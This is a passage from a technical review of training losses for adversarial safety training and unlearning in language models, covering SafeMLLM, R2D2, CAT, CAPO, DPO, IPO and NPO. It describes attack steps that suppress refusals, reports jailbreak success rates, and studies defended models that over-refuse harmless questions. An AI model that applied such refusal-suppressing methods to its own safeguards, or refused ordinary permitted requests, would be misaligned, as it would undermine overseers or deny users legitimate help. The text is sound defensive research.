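The direct remedy is to add an *anchor term*, −log p_c, which is ordinary cross-entropy on the affirmative reply. In the example with p_c at 10⁻⁶, the anchor is 13.8 while the pairwise loss is 0.001. In the table above, the anchor is 3.27 for the row where the stray token wins and 0.21 for the row where "Sure" wins. An anchor loss of A means that p_c equals e⁻ᴬ, so at an anchor loss of 0.1 the model writes that opening about 90% of the time.

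With a coefficient λ on the pairwise part, the combined loss is

L = −log p_c + λ log(1 + p_r / p_c)

The anchor contributes −∇log p_c to the gradient, and the pairwise part contributes −λw ∇log p_c + λw ∇log p_r. Together they give

∇L = −(1 + λw) ∇log p_c + λw ∇log p_r

With λ = 1 and a dominant refusal, the loss raises the probability of the affirmative reply with a weight of about 2 and lowers that of the refusal with a weight of about 1. As the affirmative reply's margin over the refusal grows, w approaches 0. The weight on the refusal then disappears and the weight on the affirmative reply settles at 1, which leaves ordinary training on c. SafeMLLM uses this sum in its attack step. Its defence step uses the same sum with the two replies swapped, so that the refusal is the wanted text.

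The anchor is lowest when the model writes exactly c every time. Trainers rarely want that, because c is only one example among many good answers. Cho and colleagues examine the same sum with the coefficient on the anchor instead of on the pairwise part. They calculate that, at common settings, the anchor contributes at least ten times as much as the pairwise part to the pull on the preferred reply. They also mapped the loss for four anchor coefficients. In their example, the original failure remained at 0.01 and 0.1, the loss behaved as intended at 1, and the model moved far from its starting point at 10, so the trainer has to tune the coefficient.

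The anchor can also fail in theory. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a small problem in which a pairwise method, choosing from a restricted set of models, wrongly extrapolates to replies that never appear in the data and lowers the probability of the preferred replies. Adding supervised training on the preferred replies does not fix this. Shared weights restrict a real network in a comparable way, but the example does not show how often such a problem arises in real training.

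Cho and colleagues propose changing the pairwise part instead. They replace p_r with a mixture of the refusal's current probability and its probability under the frozen starting model. The mixture cannot fall below a fixed share of the starting value, so suppressing the refusal soon stops lowering the loss, which can then fall further only if p_c rises. They prove that if the loss falls at every step, an equal mixture keeps p_c at half its starting value or more. This rules out the collapse to 10⁻⁶ if the affirmative reply was reasonably probable to begin with.

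### Replies of different lengths

A longer text usually has a lower total log-probability. Suppose the affirmative reply has 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and the refusal has 5 tokens with an average of −0.1. The totals are −10 and −0.5, so the margin is −9.5 and w is above 0.9999.

Some of that gap reflects a real difference in how predictable the tokens are, but much of it comes from length. If training raised every token of the reply to −0.1, the reply would be as predictable per token as the refusal, but the margin would still be −1.5 and w would be 0.82. *SimPO* (2024) describes how, when the preferred reply is the longer one, the loss forces the model to inflate the probabilities of long sequences so that the reply becomes more probable than the shorter one.

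The effect on the refusal is more worrying here. A full answer of 200 tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.5, has a total log-probability of −100. If training does not improve the answer much, the margin reaches zero only when the refusal's probability has fallen to about 10⁻⁴³. Until then w stays close to 1, and the loss behaves like the constant-strength baseline that produced "when when when", so the floor is too low to protect the text.

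The loss can also fail in the opposite case, when c is much shorter than r. Let c be the single word "Sure", with a probability of 0.001, and let r be one particular refusal of 60 tokens, with an average log-probability of −0.3 per token. The total log-probabilities are −6.9 and −18, so the margin is already about 11 and w is about 0.00002. A model that refuses nearly every time would receive almost no training signal, because the probability of that exact refusal is already tiny.

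Averaging over tokens removes most of this distortion. In the 20-token example the margin becomes −0.5 − (−0.1) = −0.4, and w drops to about 0.6. SimPO is a pairwise loss built on such averages. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out its two further settings, a scale β and a target margin γ. With |c| and |r| for the numbers of tokens, the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ((β / |c|) log p_c − (β / |r|) log p_r − γ)

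The scale β is needed because the averages are small. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the weight falls to 0.007 only when the averages differ by 5. For a five-token refusal, that means a total log-probability of −25 or lower. With β = 10, a difference of 0.5 is enough. Averaging also gives each refusal token in the example four times the force of each reply token, because the loss divides the refusal's total by 5 and the reply's by 20.

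Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection to averages in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They point out that nobody knows how to sample text from a length-normalised probability, so ranking texts correctly by their averages may have little bearing on what the model writes. Comparing openings of similar length avoids both problems. Yin and colleagues collect only affirmative openings because writing a full tailored reply to every harmful query would take manual work. Using only openings also keeps the two texts closer in length.

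### What the pair leaves out

Fixing the lengths does not fix the choice of texts. The pair contains one refusal, and the model may have many.

Like plain unlikelihood, the pairwise loss can fall for the wrong reason even within one refusal sentence. Suppose the affirmative opening has a probability of 0.01 and, as in the earlier example, training makes only the last word of "I cannot help with that" unlikely. The pairwise loss drops from 4.3 to 0.007, and the weight w also drops to 0.007. Plain unlikelihood would keep lowering the probabilities of the other tokens, but here the fading weight, which is useful elsewhere, stops training while the model still refuses.

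A pairwise loss can similarly miss refusals that open with a different word. Suppose the first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.60, "Unfortunately" with 0.30, "Sure" with 0.05 and something else with 0.05, and the pair ranks "Sure" above "Sorry". If training reaches a margin of 5 by moving both logits equally, "Sure" ends at 85% and "Unfortunately" at 12%. If it reaches the same margin by lowering "Sorry" alone, "Unfortunately" ends at 75% and "Sure" at 12%. The loss is 0.007 in both cases. Rewording is therefore mainly a danger when the model or the input makes it easy to lower the refusal's probability but hard to raise the affirmative reply's. An anchor would distinguish the two cases, with a value of 0.16 in the first and 2.1 in the second.

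A trainer could also replace p_r with P, the summed probability of several refusals. The loss becomes log(1 + P / p_c), which pushes each refusal down in proportion to its current probability. If "Sorry" became less likely and "Unfortunately" took its place, the push would shift to "Unfortunately". Computing the sum takes one pass of the network for every phrase, or every distinct opening, and the loss covers only the refusals included in the sum.

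Varying the wording across training examples takes less effort. Yin and colleagues have gpt-4-turbo write both texts for each query and ask it for different styles and structures. Xhonneux and colleagues simply use "Sorry, I can't do that." as the safe reply to every harmful prompt. Their defence method encourages the refusal, so one sentence may be enough.

If c is only an affirmative opening, the model can still refuse after it, because neither part of the loss covers the text that follows c. Suppose c is "Sure, here is how to do that." and the model writes it 90% of the time. The anchor is then about 0.1 and the pairwise loss is close to zero. But the model may continue with "However, I am not able to explain this" in 80% of those cases, so it refuses in 72% of its replies overall. When the refusal is a mistake, the trainer can use a complete answer as c, since the answer is harmless.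 The Python question needs only a one-sentence answer, so the length problem stays small.

The choice of c also determines how far training has to move the model. In the earlier example, "I" had a probability of 0.80 as the first token, and "Use" and "Run" had 0.10 each. With "Use" as the affirmative token, the margin starts at −2.1, and reaching 5 takes a shift of about 3.5 in each logit. With "Sure", which this model almost never produces there (probability 0.001), the margin starts at −6.7 and the shift is about 5.8. Larger shifts affect other contexts more, and in the second case they teach the model an opening it did not need. Sampling c from the model's own non-refusing replies avoids this, if there are any to sample.

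### DPO moves the zero point

The most widely known pairwise loss is *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues developed for training on human judgements of which of two replies is better. It adds a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the starting model. Its derivation has four steps:

1. Assume a hidden reward R for each reply, and look for the model that earns the most reward while paying a penalty, with coefficient β, for moving away from the reference model. That model's probabilities are p(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes them add up to one.
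2. Solve for the reward: R(x, y) = β log(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).
3. Assume that a person prefers c to r with probability σ(R(x, c) − R(x, r)), a standard model of choice named after Bradley and Terry. Z(x) is the same for both replies and cancels.
4. Take the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss.

Writing m_ref for the reference model's margin, the result is

L_DPO = −log σ(β(m − m_ref))

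DPO with β = 1 and m_ref = 0 is the pairwise loss from the start of this section. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they don't affect the gradient's direction, only its weight, which becomes βσ(−β(m − m_ref)). (An appendix to the DPO paper prints this weight with the two replies swapped, but the main text is correct.) NPO, a loss from unlearning, keeps only the half of DPO's formula that concerns the unwanted text.

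At the start of training, m equals m_ref, so the DPO loss is 0.693 for every pair, however strongly the model refuses. After that, the loss depends on how far m has risen above m_ref. Suppose the margin starts at −5 and rises to −2. With β = 1, the DPO loss is −log σ(3) = 0.049, with a weight of 0.047. The loss is nearly zero, but the refusal is still e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the affirmative reply. Without a reference model, the loss would be 2.13, with a weight of 0.88.

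According to Chen and colleagues, if the reference model makes the rejected reply more probable by a log-ratio of k, the trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if the DPO loss on that pair is at or below −log σ(βk). For k = 5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.0067. They also trained three models with DPO on a dataset of human preferences. For one of them, Pythia-2.8B, they report that fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs had changed order by the point of lowest validation loss. Mistaken refusals start out misranked almost by definition, so this result is discouraging for attempts to fix them with DPO alone. However, the pairs in that experiment were ordinary human preferences, which are often ambiguous, and a clear refusal against a clear answer may be easier to learn.

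Both the loss and the final margin depend heavily on β. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' work, the loss at a margin of −2 is 0.55, and the sigmoid part of the weight is still 0.43. Chen and colleagues show that if a share a of raters prefer c, perfect training would end with a ratio of the two probabilities equal to the reference model's ratio multiplied by (a / (1 − a)) raised to the power 1/β. With 95% agreement and β = 1, the margin rises from −5 only to −2.1, so the refusal is still more likely. With β = 0.1, it rises to about 24. If the preference is absolute, as when a trainer declares that the answer always beats the refusal, the ideal margin is infinite.

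Dropping the reference model sets the margin's zero point at equal probability for the two replies, which is where someone removing refusals wants it. It may also let the model drift further from its starting weights. Chen and colleagues varied the reference model's weight in the loss from zero to double, and compared how often the trained model ranked its training pairs correctly with how often a GPT-4 judge favored its replies. Both measures rose together while the model stayed near its starting weights. Further away, the ranking kept improving but the judge favored the replies less often. A growing margin is therefore weak evidence of good text once a model has moved far from its starting weights.

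In adversarial training, the trainer must also decide which input to give the reference model. Xhonneux and colleagues give the reference model the clean prompt and the trained model the perturbed one. They report that giving both models the perturbed prompt made training with DPO unstable.

### IPO aims at a finite margin

When one reply is always preferred to the other, a larger margin always lowers the DPO loss a little. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports Azar and colleagues' objection that the trained model may therefore move too far from the reference model and become deterministic. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes this to the implied reward in the derivation above, which has no upper limit and so can outweigh the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

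Azar and colleagues' alternative is *identity preference optimisation*, or IPO, which replaces the unlimited reward with the probability of being preferred, a number between 0 and 1. The loss for one pair is a squared distance:

L_IPO = (m − m_ref − 1 / (2β))²

It is zero when the margin has improved on the reference model by exactly 1 / (2β). With β = 0.1 that is an improvement of 5. If the margin overshoots, the gradient changes sign and pushes it back. For a margin that starts at −5, the net force on it (the negative slope of each loss) is as follows:

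| Current margin | Pairwise loss without a reference | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 10 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.047 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | −10 |

The important difference between the columns is where each one reaches or approaches zero. Their sizes are not comparable, because a trainer can rescale any loss through the step size. IPO reaches zero here at a margin of 0, where the refusal and the answer are equally likely. This pair would need β = 0.05 to end at a margin of 5, but with that setting a pair that started at −15 would end at −5. IPO, like DPO, measures improvement from the starting margin, so a trainer who wants one β to remove the refusal for every prompt has to set it for the worst case.

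A finite margin does not determine the absolute probabilities either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO, like DPO, keeps the ratio of the two probabilities near the reference model's ratio but does not keep each probability near its own starting value. If both log-probabilities fall by 10, the loss does not change.

IPO seems to reduce the drift. *Gradient-Gated DPO* compares it with DPO on the small model Pythia-410M. Under DPO, the margin grew by 14.45, while the log-probability of the preferred replies fell by 11.90 and that of unrelated replies by 27.55. Under the paper's version of IPO, the margin grew by 8.48, and the log-probabilities fell by 0.95 and 7.82 respectively. The preferred replies still became less likely, although the loss is meant to favour them.

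## Evidence from adversarial training

In adversarial training, the attack step uses these losses to suppress refusals, and the defence step uses them with the two texts swapped to suppress harmful replies. Most of the available measurements come from the defence step.

### Why SafeMLLM avoids plain unlikelihood

The simplest simulated attack only raises the probability of an affirmative reply. Yin and colleagues, citing earlier work, point out that the model can still refuse after such an attack because refusals can remain probable enough. They therefore wanted a second loss term that lowers the refusal's probability. They considered a plain unlikelihood loss on a predefined refusal but rejected it as too strong, saying it causes the model to generate "meaningless texts".

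SafeMLLM instead combines an anchor with the pairwise loss and multiplies the pairwise loss by 0.1. In the combined gradient from the previous section, the affirmative reply then has a weight between 1 and 1.1, and the refusal has a weight between 0 and 0.1. The attack is therefore mostly ordinary cross-entropy on the affirmative reply, plus a small term that lowers the refusal's probability.

A simulated attack that produces nonsense is worse than a wasted step because it can dominate the defence loss. Suppose one perturbation gives the affirmative reply a probability of 0.9 and the refusal 0.01. The defence step's anchor on the refusal is then 4.6, and the model learns something useful by reducing it. Another perturbation scrambles the output, giving the affirmative reply a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the refusal 10⁻⁹. The anchor is now 20.7, so this example has a much larger loss even though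 the model wrote nothing harmful. Most of the update would teach the model to refuse after scrambled input, and the model would learn little about resisting the inputs that matter.

### How well the SafeMLLM defence works

Yin and colleagues tested the defence on six models that read images and text: the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of MiniGPT-v4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. They used six attacks, four in which the attacker can use the model's weights and gradients and two in which the attacker can only send it inputs. The main measure is the *attack success rate*, the percentage of replies that gpt-4-turbo judged harmful.

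They compared SafeMLLM with R2D2 and CAT, two earlier defences for text-only models. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues introduced R2D2 in *HarmBench* (2024), and Xhonneux and colleagues introduced CAT. The table gives average attack success rates, in percent, over the six models.

| Attack | What it alters | No added defence | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | Image | 64.0 | 32.0 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
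| VAA | Image | 35.8 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GCG | Text | 59.0 | 23.2 | 9.7 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | Text | 81.2 | 41.3 | 26.0 | 0.2 |
| FigStep | Image and text | 35.0 | 26.0 | 18.7 | 0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Image and text | 16.5 | 11.4 | 7.9 | 0.1 |

The improvements are large, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. Yin and colleagues applied R2D2 and CAT to each model's language component alone and then reconnected it to the image encoder. SafeMLLM also trained the part that connects the two, and its training included questions about images.

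The results for ordinary safety fine-tuning show why the attack step is needed. VLGuard, which trains a model on harmful images and questions paired with safe replies, reduced FigStep's average success rate on the two LLaVA models from 43% to 1%. It reduced the rate for ImgJP, which optimises an image using the model's gradients, only from 67% to 62%.

SafeMLLM did little harm to general ability. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of 217 questions about images, the total score rose for five of the six models and fell from 29.8 to 29.1 for InstructBLIP-7B. Some of the gains may come from the 500 ordinary image questions in the training data. But the score for reading text in images, one of the skills MM-Vet tests, fell from 22.6 to 13.5 for InstructBLIP-7B and from 14.2 to 9.3 for MiniGPT-v4-13B.

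### What happens when parts of the SafeMLLM loss are missing

Yin and colleagues also removed parts of the loss and retrained the three 13B models. These are the success rates of the ImgJP attack, in percent:

| Training loss | MiniGPT-v4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No pairwise loss | 23 | 18 | 0 |
| No anchor | 8 | 20 | 0 |

The pairwise loss clearly contributes, even with a coefficient of only 0.1. Yin and colleagues removed each term from the attack and defence steps at the same time, so the table does not show in which step the loss matters more. On LLaVA, every version of the defence stopped the attack, so those results do not show what each term contributes. Yin and colleagues attribute the defence's success there to LLaVA's language component, which already had safety training.

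A model that produces word salad can also look robust by its attack success rate, because the instructions to gpt-4-turbo count a reply as harmless if it avoids the request and offers something unrelated. This happened when the anchor was removed. On the harmful training questions with perturbed inputs, the updated model wrote strings of word fragments, with an occasional "legal" or "truth" among them, or repeated "safe" over and over. With the anchor, it gave fluent refusals to the same questions.

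Their plots of log-probabilities explain the result. With the pairwise loss alone, the margin between the refusal and the affirmative reply grew a great deal, but both texts became very improbable. The previous section derived this failure from the loss's dependence on only the ratio of the two probabilities, and here it appears in full-size models. The anchor also helped the attack step early in training, when the combined loss quickly raised the probability of the affirmative reply and the pairwise loss alone did not.

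However, none of the experiments replaced the pairwise loss with plain unlikelihood, so they did not test the claim that motivated the design, that plain unlikelihood leads to meaningless text. The claim agrees with the derivation and may well be true, but the only garbled text in the paper comes from the pairwise loss without its anchor. A direct test would keep the anchor, swap the pairwise loss for plain unlikelihood at the same coefficient, and compare what the model writes under the two perturbations.

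Yin and colleagues varied the coefficient on the pairwise loss from 0.001 to 10 on MiniGPT-v4-13B. Robustness improved as the coefficient increased to 0.1, and differed by only 2 percentage points between 0.1 and 10. They measured robustness by the attack success rate, which would not reveal a gradual decline in the quality of the text.

They also trained without the loss on ordinary questions, and the model over-refused. When asked how many sinks were in a picture of a bathroom, it declined on safety grounds. gpt-4-turbo rated the answers to ordinary questions from 1 to 10. The average was 2.1 for MiniGPT-v4 and 2.0 for InstructBLIP, compared with 6.8 and 7.3 under the full loss. LLaVA's average barely changed (7.3, compared with 7.5 under the full loss). So the anchor keeps the refusals readable, but it does not restrict them to harmful requests.

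### R2D2 and the loss on ordinary conversations

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) is an earlier defence for text-only models. Its defence step adds up three losses:

- The *toward loss* is ordinary cross-entropy on a fixed refusal sentence, so it is an anchor on the refusal.
- The *away loss* lowers the probability of the harmful reply that the simulated attack aimed for. It has the form −log(1 − p), which is bounded unlikelihood.
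- The *utility loss* is cross-entropy on ordinary conversations.

Mazeika and colleagues say only that they added the third term to preserve the model's usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues go further, saying that R2D2 needed the term to avoid degenerate behaviour such as answering every prompt with the same generic refusal. SafeMLLM's scores without its own utility loss make that claim plausible.

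Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 from the base version of Mistral 7B, using the training code for the chat model Zephyr. The GCG attack succeeded against R2D2 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. They acknowledged that the improvement was smaller against attacks unlike the one used in training. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10 and Mistral 7B Instruct scored 6.5. They concluded that adversarial training can greatly improve robustness while preserving general performance.

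The drop looks larger against the ordinary Zephyr-7B, which Mazeika and colleagues call the natural comparison. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 5.74 for R2D2 and 7.28 for Zephyr-7B. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so the adversarial losses do not explain the whole gap.

### CAT and its cut-offs

R2D2 is slow because its attack step searches for actual text. CAT (continuous adversarial training) perturbs the token embeddings instead, which takes far less computation. Like R2D2, it uses toward, away and utility losses, but its away loss is plain unlikelihood. SafeMLLM does not test an anchor combined with plain unlikelihood. CAT comes close to that test, but it uses the combination in the defence step and reverses the roles of the two texts.

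In preliminary experiments, Xhonneux and colleagues found that the unbounded away loss tended to dominate training. When training pushed this loss very far, models generally stopped answering harmless requests, and the toward loss caused similar problems. They describe this as overfitting to the safety objective and do not mention garbled text. The toward loss probably kept the models fluent because it always trains the same readable sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that", and the probability taken from harmful replies can shift to that sentence.

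They added the preset cut-offs to prevent this. The cut-offs were usually 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss (−7.5 on Llama 2). If the losses are total log-probabilities, as in the paper's formulas, training largely stops promoting the refusal once the refusal's probability passes 61%, and largely stops suppressing the harmful reply once that reply's probability falls below 0.7%. If the code averages over tokens, as training code often does, these figures apply to a typical token instead of the whole text.

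The formula in the paper appears to have the two cases the wrong way round. For a loss L′ and a cut-off c, it reads:

- L = 0.999c + 0.001L′ if L′ is above c
- L = L′ if L′ is at or below c

Both losses fall as training succeeds, so this version would nearly switch off training at the start and restore it to full strength after the goal had been reached. The appendix says instead that the method clamps values *below* the threshold, which makes sense. Exchanging the two conditions gives the apparent intention:

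| State of training | Loss | Gradient multiplier as printed | Multiplier with the conditions exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal at 14% | Toward, 2.0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Refusal at 90% | Toward, 0.1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Harmful reply at 37% | Away, −1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Harmful reply at 0.03% | Away, −8 | 1 | 0.001 |

With the conditions exchanged, the toward cut-off has one advantage over the fading weight in the pairwise loss because it depends on the refusal's own probability instead of a ratio. CAT therefore keeps promoting the refusal until the model writes it.

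### A result against bounded unlikelihood

Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's bounded away loss and report a considerably worse trade-off than with plain unlikelihood and a cut-off, even though bounded unlikelihood already has a floor. They could not find any setting that made a model robust while keeping some of its usefulness.

This is the most direct comparison of the two losses in adversarial training, but it takes up only a few lines of the paper and includes no numbers. R2D2 is a partial counterexample, since it used the bounded loss and still produced a fairly robust model that could hold a conversation. CAT uses a different kind of attack, and the bounded loss may suit that attack less well.

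The gradients suggest another possible explanation. As with the refusal sentence earlier, bounded unlikelihood pushes hardest on the most predictable tokens of the harmful reply, which are often ordinary words that the model also uses in harmless answers. Plain unlikelihood largely spares these tokens at first, and the cut-off ends the push before it does much damage elsewhere. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. It also assumes that each token is penalized separately, whereas the formula in *HarmBench* applies −log(1 − p) to the probability of the whole text. The push on the text's log-probability then has strength p / (1 − p), or about 0.01 for a text with a probability of 1%. A long harmful reply always has a tiny total probability, so the loss would hardly affect it. Xhonneux and colleagues do not specify which form they tried.

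### CAPO and the finite margin

CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation), from the same paper, replaces the toward and away losses with IPO. It uses no ordinary conversations and effectively no cut-offs. With β at 0.25, the target improvement in the margin is 2. For example, if the original model's log-probability for the refusal exceeds that for the harmful reply by 8 on the clean prompt, and the perturbation reduces this margin to −3, the target margin under attack is 10, because the reference model is given the clean prompt. That is slightly safer than the original model without an attack.

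On the small model Phi-3-mini, CAPO did better than CAT. The PAIR attack, which has another language model rewrite the request, succeeded 40% of the time against both the original model and CAT but never against CAPO. The MT-Bench scores were 8.14 for the original, 7.39 for CAT and 7.53 for CAPO. On Gemma-2B, the two methods were about equal in quality, but the GCG attack succeeded 17.5% of the time against CAPO and 5% against CAT. Each attack used only 40 harmful requests, so one request changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points. The two methods differed in training length and attack strength as well as in the loss.

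A more informative experiment varied β within CAPO, where a smaller β means a larger target margin. With the smallest β, Gemma scored about 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, which is what guessing among four options would give. Raising β to 0.5 brought the score to 38%, close to the original model's 38.9%. The larger margins did make the model harder to attack. Still, this is good evidence that a trainer who wants to suppress one text in favour of another should choose a target margin instead of maximising the margin.

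Xhonneux and colleagues also ran their IPO loss without any attack step, along with NPO, whose loss includes only the unwanted text. Neither made the models noticeably more robust. NPO lowered MMLU scores more than IPO did on both models (2.1 points against 0.1 on Gemma, and 6.4 against 4.1 on Phi-3-mini). On two other tests, both of science questions, IPO did better in three of four comparisons. These results modestly support including a wanted text in the loss, although multiple-choice scores don't measure whether free-form replies remain readable.

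### How often the defended models refuse harmless questions

Standard evaluations can miss over-refusal completely. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, researchers usually run MMLU without the *chat template*, the formatting that marks a message as part of a conversation. Without it, R2D2 scored 61.7% and the ordinary Zephyr model 60.3%, so the defence did not appear to reduce performance. Xhonneux and colleagues then asked the models 5,700 MMLU questions in chat form and counted refusals. They also wrote 40 harmless requests as commands, the form that harmful requests take in the training data. One of them, "Tell me how to kill a linux process", is almost the same as the Python question.

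| Model | MMLU questions refused | Share of 5,700 | Harmless commands answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, original | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Zephyr with CAT | 217 | 3.8% | 99% |
| Zephyr with R2D2 | 308 | 5.4% | 42.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 0 | 0% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini with CAT | 20 | 0.4% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini with CAPO | 2 | 0.04% | 90% |

(The paper's main results table labels the defended Zephyr model CAPO, but the text and the list of settings indicate that it is CAT. Since 99% is impossible with 40 requests, it is best read as "nearly all".)

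All three methods made the models refuse harmless questions that the original models had answered. The worst model differed between the two tests, so a trainer who used only one would miss much of the problem. Zephyr with CAT refused 217 exam questions but hardly any commands, while Phi-3-mini with CAT refused few exam questions but about a third of the commands.

R2D2's refusals depended partly on grammar. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Most of the harmful requests in its training data are commands, so the model seems to have learned to associate commands with refusal. The toward and away losses apply only to replies to harmful requests, so the model can't learn from them which features of those requests matter. It has to learn this from the ordinary conversations in the utility loss. In R2D2's training, those conversations evidently included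 too few plain commands to correct the association, or had too little weight.

CAPO had the fewest refusals on Phi-3-mini without using any ordinary conversations. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this to its reference model, which discourages large departures from the original model. The finite target margin could also explain the result, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

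The MMLU refusal counts may be too low. The appendix gives "Sorry" as the paper's refusal keyword, which fits models trained on "Sorry, I can't do that". If the researchers used that keyword for the MMLU counts, they missed any refusal that didn't contain it. They may have missed some of R2D2's refusals this way, because R2D2 learned to refuse in a different training run.

### Looser cut-offs still cost quality

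CAT's cut-offs are a compromise between robustness and usefulness. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, applied CAT to six models with less strict cut-offs, so that training eased off sooner and the models were more likely to stay useful. For example, moving the away cut-off from −5 to −3 would stop the push when the harmful reply was still at about 5% instead of 0.7%.

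They measured quality by how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older reference model, after correcting for length. At 50%, the two models are equally good. They also developed ER-CAT, a variant that penalizes uneven scaling in the model's embedding matrix. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT | GCG success, original | GCG success, CAT |
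|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 | 84.6 | 12.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 | 74.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 41.0 | 23.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 | 11.2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 | 71.2 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 | 41.8 | 18.0 |

Even with the looser cut-offs, CAT lowered the average win rate from 83% to 47%. The two models that kept the most quality, Qwen2.5 and Llama-2, were also the easiest to attack afterwards. The main results include no run with the original cut-offs, so they do not show how much loosening them helped. The reason the answers got worse is also unclear from these results, because refusals, terse replies and broken sentences would all lower a win rate.

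ER-CAT's gains on Vicuna and Mistral have two possible causes, because Fu and Wang both added the penalty and reduced the weight on the toward and away losses from 0.5 to 0.1. The lower weight should help preserve quality by itself. When they varied the penalty's strength on Vicuna and Qwen2.5, neither the win rate nor the attack success rate showed a steady trend, so the lower weight may plausibly explain part of the improvement.

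### An attack step without a refusal sentence

Fu and Wang also cite refusal-feature adversarial training, which Yu and colleagues published in 2025. Its attack step removes a component associated with refusing from the network's activations, rather than scoring a pair of texts. The trainer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests without that component. The attack therefore doesn't depend on the wording of a refusal or an affirmative reply, and it has no loss that could fall without limit.

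SafeMLLM's attack step computes the probability of both texts, so the trainer can use the anchor to check whether the perturbed model is likely to comply. Removing a component doesn't produce these probabilities. The trainer would have to compute them separately, or sample some replies, to find out whether the altered model complies with harmful requests or has stopped making sense.

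## Evidence from unlearning, where there is only a text to suppress

Unlearning usually targets private details and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. The surest way to remove this content would be to retrain the model from scratch without it, but that usually costs too much, so researchers fine-tune the existing model instead. They call the content they want to remove the *forget set* and the rest of the data the *retain set*. For each question in the forget set, they have an answer the model should stop giving, but often no answer it should give instead. This makes unlearning the cleanest test of plain unlikelihood. Adversarial training nearly always suppresses one text while training on another, so its results rarely show what suppression does alone.

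### Collapse under plain unlikelihood

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, ran this test on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 authors and then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them (2, 10 or 20 authors), passing over the forget set ten times. They used two measures:

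- *Model utility* combines nine scores. Three of them (the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's wording and the right answer, and the preference for right answers over wrong ones) are computed on each of three sets of questions, about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general knowledge. The combination is a harmonic mean, so one very low score is enough to ruin it. If eight scores were 0.8 and the ninth 0.001, the utility would be 0.009.
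- *Forget quality* compares the unlearned model with a model trained without the forget set. For each forgotten question, the researchers compute how probable some wrong answers are relative to the right one. A statistical test then checks whether these ratios have the same distribution in both models. Forget quality is the p-value of that test, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

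A high p-value shows only that the test found no difference. The 1% task covers two authors with just 40 questions in total, so the test can easily miss a difference, which may partly explain why this task looks easier.

Plain unlikelihood failed on both measures. Utility quickly dropped to zero, which Zhang and colleagues call "catastrophic collapse". Forget quality rose briefly and then fell as well. In the 1% task it peaked at the sixth gradient step, and in the larger tasks it never reached 0.05. Forget quality fell even though the collapsed model no longer gave the old answers, because it measures resemblance to a model that never saw the forget set. Such a model still answers in fluent sentences with the wrong facts, while the collapsed model writes gibberish.

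*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, after it was trained with plain unlikelihood to forget 10% of the authors. When asked about the professions of one author's parents, a mechanic and a florist, the model wrote "always always always" and kept repeating the word. Three standard measures of how much the model remembered all gave 0.00, the best possible score, because measures of this kind cannot distinguish forgetting from collapse.

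Li and colleagues also sampled replies from the original model and tracked their probabilities during training. The most likely replies gained probability at first and lost it later. This fits the earlier derivation, in which the runner-up gains probability first and continued suppression causes the damage.

*Stable Forgetting* (2025) explains some of the later damage. It proves that under plain unlikelihood the weights and gradients of a simple feed-forward network can grow without bound. This is compatible with the earlier result that the slope on a logit never exceeds 1, because the slope on a weight is the slope on the logit multiplied by the activations that the weight acts on. Those activations can grow as other layers' weights grow.

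### Deriving NPO from DPO

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is *negative preference optimization*, or NPO. Written out for a preferred reply c and a rejected reply r, the DPO loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(β log(p_c / p_ref,c) − β log(p_r / p_ref,r))

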